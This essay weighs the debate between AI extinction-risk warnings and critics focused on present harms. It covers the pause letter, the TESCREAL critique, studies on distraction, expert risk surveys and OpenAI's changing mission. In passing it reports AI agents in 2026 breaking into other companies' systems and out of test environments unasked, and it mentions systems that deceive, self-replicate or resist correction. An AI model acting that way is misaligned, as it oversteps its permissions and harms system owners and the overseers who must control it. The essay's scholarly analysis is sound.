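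The May statement avoided such problems by asking for nothing specific. It reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction. Only the press release mentions present harms, which it says are "crucial" to address.

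Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major replied to the pause letter. In their 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, they had warned that language models string words together by probability, without understanding, and reproduce the prejudices in their training data. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), they named three harms that they thought the letter had ignored: companies exploit workers and take data to build their products, synthetic media spreads prejudice and pollutes public information, and power is concentrating in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what the models produce. They also wanted people affected by AI to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

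Gebru and colleagues overstate their case when they charge that the letter addressed none of these harms. The letter raises concerns about propaganda, proposes watermarks, and opposes leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", a line the reply quotes with approval. But it does not mention the treatment of workers or the taking of data. The two sides also needed some of the same rules, because verifying a pause on training models beyond GPT-4's size would have required the disclosure that Gebru and colleagues wanted.

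### Whether speculative risks displace present harms

Gebru and colleagues mainly complained that imagined dangers distract people from real ones. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls such dangers "wishful worries". Some prominent people do rank existential risks above present harms. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told an interviewer in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton said that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

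Tegmark's remark is true, but it doesn't settle how to divide attention. People at risk of a heart attack, for example, still go to the dentist. A critic who claims displacement needs evidence that work on one kind of risk has reduced work on the other.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Ethics papers, which covered harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed at roughly 5–7% and grew in number from 318 a year to 1,213. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

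These figures don't show that safety research drove ethics out. Nearly 88% of the papers accepted in 2025 were in neither category, so both fields could have grown at the expense of something else. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point about attention and resources in general, and argues that if there has to be a conflict, the two fields should join forces against people who want to speed up AI.

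The new safety research was not mostly about extinction either. About 72% of it concerned interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

Silva and Oduro found that the two fields study different things. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. Part of this gap arises because Silva and Oduro usually classified studies of social bias in language models as ethics. But their separate vocabulary check, which didn't depend on those labels, found that only three of 254 papers on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Roytburg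 and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of research collaborations stayed within one field or the other.

The separation matters more when companies decide which risks to act on. Frontier labs publish safety frameworks that list the dangers that would make them add safeguards or stop. According to Silva and Oduro, these mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination. The AI developer Cohere and the chipmaker Nvidia do include it, and Nvidia's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee. Under a typical framework, a model could treat Black job applicants unfairly without triggering any of the lab's safety rules.

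### Lazar and Nelson's broader idea of safety

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, asked in the journal *Science* who gets to define safety. The Social Science Research Council's excerpt from their article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, says that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with existing systems. That is closer to evidence of displacement than a count of papers is, though companies might have cut those teams anyway to save money.

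Lazar and Nelson argued that purely technical work can't deal with either present or future dangers, and that researchers should take a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains this in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying AI's risks within the social systems the technology is part of.

In a well-known case from American health care, an algorithm selected too few Black patients for extra care. Its designers had used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of need, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were just as ill. Finding the problem required knowing how hospitals treat people, because the algorithm predicted costs well and would have passed a test of its accuracy.

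Researchers usually call this bias, but it is also an alignment failure, because the system pursued a target that differed from what people wanted. Safety measures can cause the same kind of harm. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's collection found that filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between kinds of harm. Under that standard, there would still be hard choices about money, but no one could dismiss a harm because of the field it belongs to.

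### Who is responsible when machines act

Another complaint in the reply is about how the letter describes machines. The letter's first question is whether we should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". Usually a government or a political party, not the machine, starts and runs a propaganda campaign, using a model that a company sold to it. Gebru and colleagues think that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides these people, and that accountability belongs with builders, not "artifacts". Gebru told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this part of "a concerted effort to hide what's going on".

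Describing a machine as an agent doesn't have to excuse its owner, however. People hold dog owners responsible for bites the owners never ordered. The same principle could cover the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 "even though no one asked them to", as one Anthropic researcher put it. Leaving out what the agents did would make it harder to understand the failure and hold the companies behind them to account. The pause letter also called for liability for "AI-caused harm", which suggests that its purpose wasn't to protect the builders.

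Hanna and Bender extend the complaint to AGI as a whole. They argue that the idea lets business leaders avoid accountability and gives cover for "abandoning the current social contract". Their examples include California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could help solve homelessness, and Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of computing power once AGI exists. They also think promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

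All these examples involve promises. Hanna and Bender treat the hope that AGI will bring abundance and the fear that it will kill everyone as two forms of one belief, and both do assume that a very powerful machine is possible. But someone who expects AGI to end poverty may want less regulation, while someone who expects it to kill everyone wants more. The charge of avoiding accountability therefore fits the people promising abundance much better than it fits those asking for a pause.

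### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later asked why so many people want to build AGI in the first place. They answered in a 2024 paper about TESCREAL, their own acronym for seven overlapping movements. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay, defines them roughly as follows:

- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living much longer.
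- **Extropianism** looks forward to settling space and creating or becoming "posthuman" minds.
- **Singularitarianism** expects people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism** is close to extropianism.
- **Rationalism** is a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.
- **Effective altruism** tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.
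- **Longtermism** treats the effects of our actions on the distant future as one of the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres first argue that a system with a specific use, such as reading X-rays, can go through standard tests, but nobody can say what a system meant for everything should be tested for. Jaiswal (2025), summarising the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that "unscoped" systems are therefore unsafe. Gebru and Torres then attribute AGI's continued popularity as a goal to the TESCREAL movements and their rich supporters, including Musk, Altman and the investor Peter Thiel.

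Gebru and Torres trace the seven movements back through transhumanism to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who tried to "improve" the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. They argue that a second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within one generation, and that the first wave's prejudices and interest in IQ survive in the later movements. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, concludes that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups and centralises power, while using the language of safety to "evade accountability".

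Much of the history is right. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised "transhumanism" in 1957, later led the British Eugenics Society. Goertzel, who popularised "AGI", wrote a *Cosmist Manifesto*, and DeepMind found its first major investor, Thiel, through the Singularity Summit.

An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and researchers now use correlation to detect racial discrimination. Whether a capable machine might seek power depends on how it works and how people train it, so proving every link between transhumanism and eugenics would not change the probability of any step in Carlsmith's argument.

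Intellectual ancestry can help explain who gets funded and heard. The four people who wrote the reply had no donor like the Musk Foundation. If a few rich people with similar beliefs pay for most of a field's early research, the field may overlook harms that don't worry them. Silva and Oduro build on Gebru and Torres and conclude that safety research's neglect of anti-Black harm is not accidental. Their figures are consistent with this but don't establish the cause. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, which are common in machine learning and reveal little about particular communities. Ethics papers also rarely named Black communities (77 of 4,226).

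Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats the seven TESCREAL movements as one ideology. Gebru and Torres count both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen as part of TESCREAL, but Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that slowing AI down would result in deaths. Brennan compares this grouping to describing both American parties as believers in liberal democracy, which is accurate and useful to someone new to American politics but doesn't explain what the parties disagree about. Globaia, an unofficial guide to the paper, notes that not everyone associated with these movements accepts all of their views. With that qualification, the label describes a social group but is a poor guide to what any one person in it thinks about AI.

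The engineering premise is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on this history. Testers can check a general model for particular dangers, such as helping to make a pathogen, but they can't check every use that millions of customers will find. Many safety researchers would agree, but would add that companies are building general models anyway, so somebody has to work on making them safer.

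### Extinction risk without longtermism

In their reply, Gebru and colleagues call longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. For a longtermist, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be that trillions of future people would never be born, and Torres fears that this view could justify sacrificing people who are alive now.

Concern about extinction doesn't need those future people. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Taking only extinction, and about eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths at 5% is

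$$0.05 \times 8\text{ billion} = 400\text{ million}.$$

If the chance of human extinction were one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would still be eight million. Longtermism matters to the case for making the risk a global priority only when the chance is extremely small. At one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is eight, and only the loss of a vast future could justify that priority.

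Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is factual. People who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years worry about it, and people who don't think so worry more about things like climate change. This is mostly right, but the philosophy still matters to anyone who thinks the probability is tiny. The size of a risk also doesn't show how much good people can do by working on it. If a research programme cut a 5% risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would save 80,000 lives on average, but nobody can measure an effect that small, whereas people can check the results of money spent on fairer hospital software.

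The case for longtermism may depend on the case for AI risk more than the reverse. Thorstad points out that many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. Anyone who rejects the argument that AI will seek power therefore has less reason to accept longtermist priorities, and more reason to work on poverty, global health or climate change. Resolving the dispute requires examining that argument, but the reply to the pause letter calls the risks "hypothetical" and "imaginary" without giving a reason why a system couldn't become powerful enough to be dangerous.

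### Whether the warnings are advertising

Gebru and colleagues also criticized the letter for "AI hype" that inflates what the systems can do. The AI Now Institute makes a similar point, that warnings of extinction make a company's products look all-powerful. The best example is the May statement, in which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei put their technology in the same sentence as nuclear war without promising to do anything differently. None of them had signed the earlier letter, whose proposed pause would have interrupted their work.

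If the accusation is that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, it is hard to maintain about the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, another Future of Life Institute project. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported the unusual mix of signatories. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds five Nobel laureates, the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. By August 2026 more than 134,000 people had signed. Most had no AI to sell, and the ban would have stopped the leading labs from building what they had told investors they were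 working towards.

This shows that many people outside the industry are sincerely worried, but not that they are right. A duke and a political strategist have no expertise in machine learning, and a critic could answer that the industry's advertising had persuaded them. People who have seen the systems provide better evidence.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Pioneer's *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives soften their language for the press but "express fear privately". If he is right,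 the executives' behavior contradicts the marketing theory, because people who exaggerate a danger to sell a product should sound more frightened in public than in private.

Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more worried. Hubinger's admission is especially hard to explain as advertising, because a company might boast that its product is dangerously powerful but has little to gain from saying that it doesn't know how to make the product safe.

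That autumn, Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quoted OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, who had begun to wonder whether things were moving too fast. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerous gap opening between AI's power and people's ability to control it. This report is more ambiguous, because a rumour that a company has a model too powerful to release could also attract investors.

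The charge can also mean that warnings help to sell AI even when they are sincere, which is harder to test. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Coxon resigned, and its record offering went ahead two months later, so the warnings evidently didn't deter investors. They may even have helped, but the company's revenue and rapidly improving models could explain the demand on their own.

The companies' actions are a better guide to their priorities than their statements. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. Both companies took steps to pause some training while they investigated their agents' break-ins, but OpenAI had also started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and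 fear of less responsible competitors.

The lab employees come close to their critics on the race to build larger models. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues had described it as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Coxon objected to a private company taking such a gamble on everyone's behalf, and suggested that stopping the race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Unlike Gebru and colleagues, he thought the machines could be "out of control" by the end of 2027.

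## Experiments and surveys on whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Gebru and colleagues' complaint that imagined dangers distract people from real ones is partly a psychological claim that experiments can test. Hoes and Gilardi tested it with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They found that reading about extinction made people take that danger more seriously, with no consistent sign that they worried less about present harms. This is good evidence about readers, but researchers and lawmakers may behave differently.

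### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about the harm AI does now, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

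Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they judged whether AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood with severity, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Participants in the third experiment answered all three questions.

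Before collecting data, Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, including the distraction hypothesis in each experiment. This stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing which one the data support. Hoes and Gilardi also corrected their results for the number of tests, because even if none of the 69 effects were real, chance would produce three or four statistically significant results at the usual 5% level.

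### What distraction would have looked like

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, those who read them should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference between the two groups for each question about present harms, with a negative difference suggesting distraction. The corrected P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

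| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How big would the impact be? | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
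| How big would the impact be? | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences run counter to the distraction argument, though only the first is large enough to confidently rule out chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed statistical significance. Alone, that result would have given the critics some support, but Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in a third experiment and found a small rise. Its uncorrected P-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the earlier one, at least among Americans. Half of the second experiment's sample was British, and the third experiment didn't include Britain.

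The headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This shows that people took in the headlines, which they would have to do to be distracted by them.

A critic could still argue that the balance between the two worries is what matters. Suppose someone rates present harms at 4 and existential risks at 2, and divides $100 of donations in the same proportion, so that present harms get $67. If extinction headlines raise the two ratings by 0.18 and 0.28, as in the first experiment, present harms get $65. The drop is small, but it happens even though the donor is now more worried about present harms.

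### From readers to institutions

Participants in 2024 had already lived through a year of extinction warnings, including the one that the heads of the leading labs signed. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, and the earlier warnings may already have affected the control group. Still, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, even when they had just read the extinction headlines.

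Respondents also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. This is strange if they took human extinction literally, and it suggests that a ten-point scale is a crude way to compare the end of humanity with job losses. The experiments make a large, immediate distraction effect on public opinion unlikely, but they provide less evidence about the possible effects of years of news coverage.

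*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals. It leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Distraction is more plausible there because a parliamentary committee has time for only so many hearings, while a reader can worry about two things at once.

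*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the political version of the argument. It examines whether talk of extinction has made politicians focus on the future, and whether such a focus would take anything away from current harms. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems hasn't fallen and has sometimes grown. This is a good answer to the claim that present harms have been forgotten, but the warnings could still have slowed the growth in attention. For example, hearings on present harms might have risen from ten to fifteen when they would otherwise have risen to twenty. Detecting that shortfall would require knowing what politicians would have done without the warnings.

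### What safety researchers study

If extinction dominated safety research, many published papers would address it. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of academic work for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed citations from 11 influential papers to find more. They kept 383 of the resulting 2,783 papers and sorted those by the risk each one addressed.

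The most common risk was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data, such as a photo of a snow-covered road sign. The second was systems that people can't monitor or understand, and the third was systems built to the wrong requirements. The smallest of the eight categories, "undesirable behavior", included some classic subjects of the extinction debate, such as agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction. Only some of its papers discussed existential risk directly, though work on misaligned goals also appeared in a larger category about enforcing control.

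The search method explains part of this result. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning, so searching for it returns many engineering papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums and most papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, which is where much of the writing on extinction appears. They stopped searching on 1 November 2023, seven months after the pause letter. Few journals could have published research responding to the letter by then, so the review mostly describes the field before the warnings became famous.

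Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review also does not show that researchers were studying the harms Gebru and colleagues had in mind. Its search had no term for discrimination or labour, and it excluded papers that applied to only one kind of use, which might rule out a study of a biased hospital algorithm. Much of what it found concerns neither extinction nor injustice. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, which runs to 2025, shows a similar pattern in later years.

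Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are more worried about the field's reputation. They argue that if people think AI safety means preventing extinction, researchers who doubt that danger may stay away, and people who reject the predictions may resist safety measures of every kind. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of the work that made aircraft and medicines safer, with existential risk as one part of it. *What Is AI Safety?* confirms that definitions of the field often emphasize catastrophe. Wikipedia's, for example, starts with accidents and misuse but adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Counting papers can't show whether this emphasis puts people off, because the papers they would have written don't exist.

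### Recruits and money

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the part of the field that worries about extinction grows, looking at its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who cares about the ethics of technology and joins a student group to meet others who do. The group reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The student later takes a job building language models and spends free time reading forum papers about making them safer. People who follow this path carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

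The community also attracted large donations. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for many effective altruist and longtermist projects through a charity called the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed after his company went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong".

This took money and people away from work on present harms only if they would otherwise have gone there. Bankman-Fried was committed to longtermist causes, so his money probably wouldn't have gone to research on working conditions for the people who filter a model's output. But a student with a general interest in ethics could have joined either field, and can't easily make a career in both. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one of the two communities in depth, so they can show how it recruits but not what the other one lost.

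Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that researchers worried about existential risk formed their own intellectual community, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its flaws. Separate institutions should reduce competition for university jobs, but also lead to fewer conversations with people who study present harms. Overall, the evidence on research is more consistent with the two fields growing in parallel than with one depriving the other of resources. This evidence is weakest on careers, where any loss would be hardest to detect.

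### How experts rank the risks

To judge whether a risk gets too little attention, we need some idea of how much it deserves. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about this. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

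The experts considered 24 risks, rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, first assuming no new precautions against AI risks and then assuming cost-effective ones.

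| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | outside the top five | about 17% | 9% |

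The top five are almost tied, and the 95% interval for power centralisation's 18% is 12% to 25%. Each expert also chose their three biggest concerns from the full list, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%.

Loss of control is harder to rank because the concern is split across categories. The closest category, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with people's, was outside the top five on both measures. But the dangerous capabilities category includes systems that deceive people, spread copies of themselves or cause mass harm because they are misaligned. With precautions, power centralisation stays above 10% and AI pursuing its own goals does not, but a difference of two percentage points is too small to show that one problem is easier to solve than the other.

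These percentages may be too high. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such volunteers may be unusually worried. They also cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than the best general forecasters do. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against adding the figures together because the categories overlap. A loss of $100 billion is also far less severe than human extinction, so the study doesn't show how likely the experts thought extinction was.

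The mix of risks at the top of the experts' ranking is more informative than the exact order. The experts put synthetic media, the concentration of power, weapons and cyberattacks all near the top. Gebru and colleagues had complained about the first two in 2023, while the frontier labs' safety frameworks concentrate on the last two. The experts also thought users and the public were the most vulnerable to the risks. They held developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with them, which is close to what Gebru and colleagues had said about who should answer for the harm.

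### What laws and policies cover

Government documents emphasise different risks. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk subdomain* uses a language model to find which of the same 24 risks appear in about 1,000 laws, proposals and other policy documents, most of them from the United States. The five most covered are security flaws, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five least covered are power centralisation, environmental harm, the devaluation of human work, risks from many AI systems interacting, and the welfare of AI itself. AI pursuing its own goals is in neither group.

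If extinction warnings had captured lawmakers' attention, loss of control should be among the subjects the documents cover most. Governments already knew how to regulate most of the leading subjects, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests as one explanation for their prominence. For example, a legislature with a privacy law can extend it to AI. The neglect of power centralisation fits the critics' complaint that governments are lenient with the companies building AI. But judging by the documents, lawmakers seem to be focusing on privacy and security rather than extinction.

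The counts are rough. The language model tends to mark a risk as covered whenever a document uses governance vocabulary, which may be why governance failure scores so high. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues ran the pilot version on more than 950 documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025). According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that took part, they chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

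A document can also mention a risk without requiring anyone to act on it. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines 21 policy instruments and finds that, for nearly nine in ten policy-risk pairs, the policy either doesn't address the risk or has no practical force. The policies include almost no coverage of monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals. If that is right, people worried about losing control of AI have won very little binding law, whether or not it drew attention away from present harms.

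Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the Lords' view, argues that neither side of the debate pays enough attention to poorer countries. It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem even before large language models.

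The documents give little sign that extinction warnings have pushed present harms out of the law. But they don't record how lawmakers spent their time or which bills they would have written without those warnings.

### What divides the two sides

The quarrel over extinction risk and present harms persists even though the two causes seem to compete so little. Different values, such as how much people care about future generations, may be one reason, but *Why They Disagree* finds that values are a small part of the argument over extinction. The study used language models to compare arguments about extinction from optimistic and pessimistic guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and identify the premises on which they disagreed.

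Predictions made up 10.7% of the premises but 25.7% of the basic disagreements. Claims about cause and effect made up 28.6% of the premises and 40.1% of the disagreements. Claims about current facts made up a smaller share of the disagreements (19.0%) than of the premises (38.6%), as did value judgments (11.1% compared with 16.6%).

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems can protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to start modifying themselves and thinks people won't get a second chance after a fatal mistake. Other optimists argue that AI won't have dangerous drives because engineers design it, whereas animals' drives evolved. Pessimists reply that AI can develop abilities and fail in ways its designers don't foresee.

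Values played a larger part when guests discussed AI companions, because they disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. Guests also did not state 42.5% of their value judgments, so the models had to infer them. The comparison is between optimists and pessimists about the same risk, whereas many critics of the AGI framing are pessimistic about present harms and sceptical about extinction.

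Still, the result supports Brennan's view that the disagreement is mainly factual, and it helps explain why more funding for both causes wouldn't end the argument. Someone confident that engineers will stay in control of AI will think money spent on preventing extinction is wasted, even if work on present harms is well funded too. Evidence about how AI systems behave is more likely to change that person's mind than evidence about how people react to headlines. The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 provide such evidence, because nobody had designed them to do it.

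## OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity

OpenAI's mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", sums up the AGI framing. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) finds much the same promise at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's version is the most useful to examine because the company started as a charity, has rewritten the promise several times and has had to defend it in court.

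### How the wording changed

In 2015 OpenAI promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Its backers committed $1 billion. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible", without the word "safely".

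The 2018 charter was more definite. OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, looks after another person's affairs and must put that person's interests first. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Its most unusual promise was to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefited everyone.

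OpenAI also warned in its charter that the mission would take "substantial resources". In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) reports that investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

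American charities describe their missions in annual tax forms. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared OpenAI's forms, and the main changes were these:

| Tax year | The mission on the form |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, help build safe AI, share plans openly |
| 2018–20 | The same, without sharing plans openly |
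| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, and deploy safe AI responsibly |
| 2022–23 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI filed the last of these tax forms in November 2025, and critics noticed that it no longer included the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argued that it would now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. But the charity's legal purpose already used the new wording before the restructuring. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, shows this wording in the charity's articles of incorporation. The form also dropped a more telling phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had appeared on every earlier form and described how OpenAI differed from an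 ordinary company.

In April 2026 Sam Altman published five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission but leaves out the fiduciary duty to humanity and the promise to help a rival. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The older promises remain in the charter, which OpenAI must keep publishing under its agreements with two state attorneys general.

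### Who can enforce the promise

Those agreements date from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation also has special voting rights that let it appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time, so Gioino confuses shares with control when he writes that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control".

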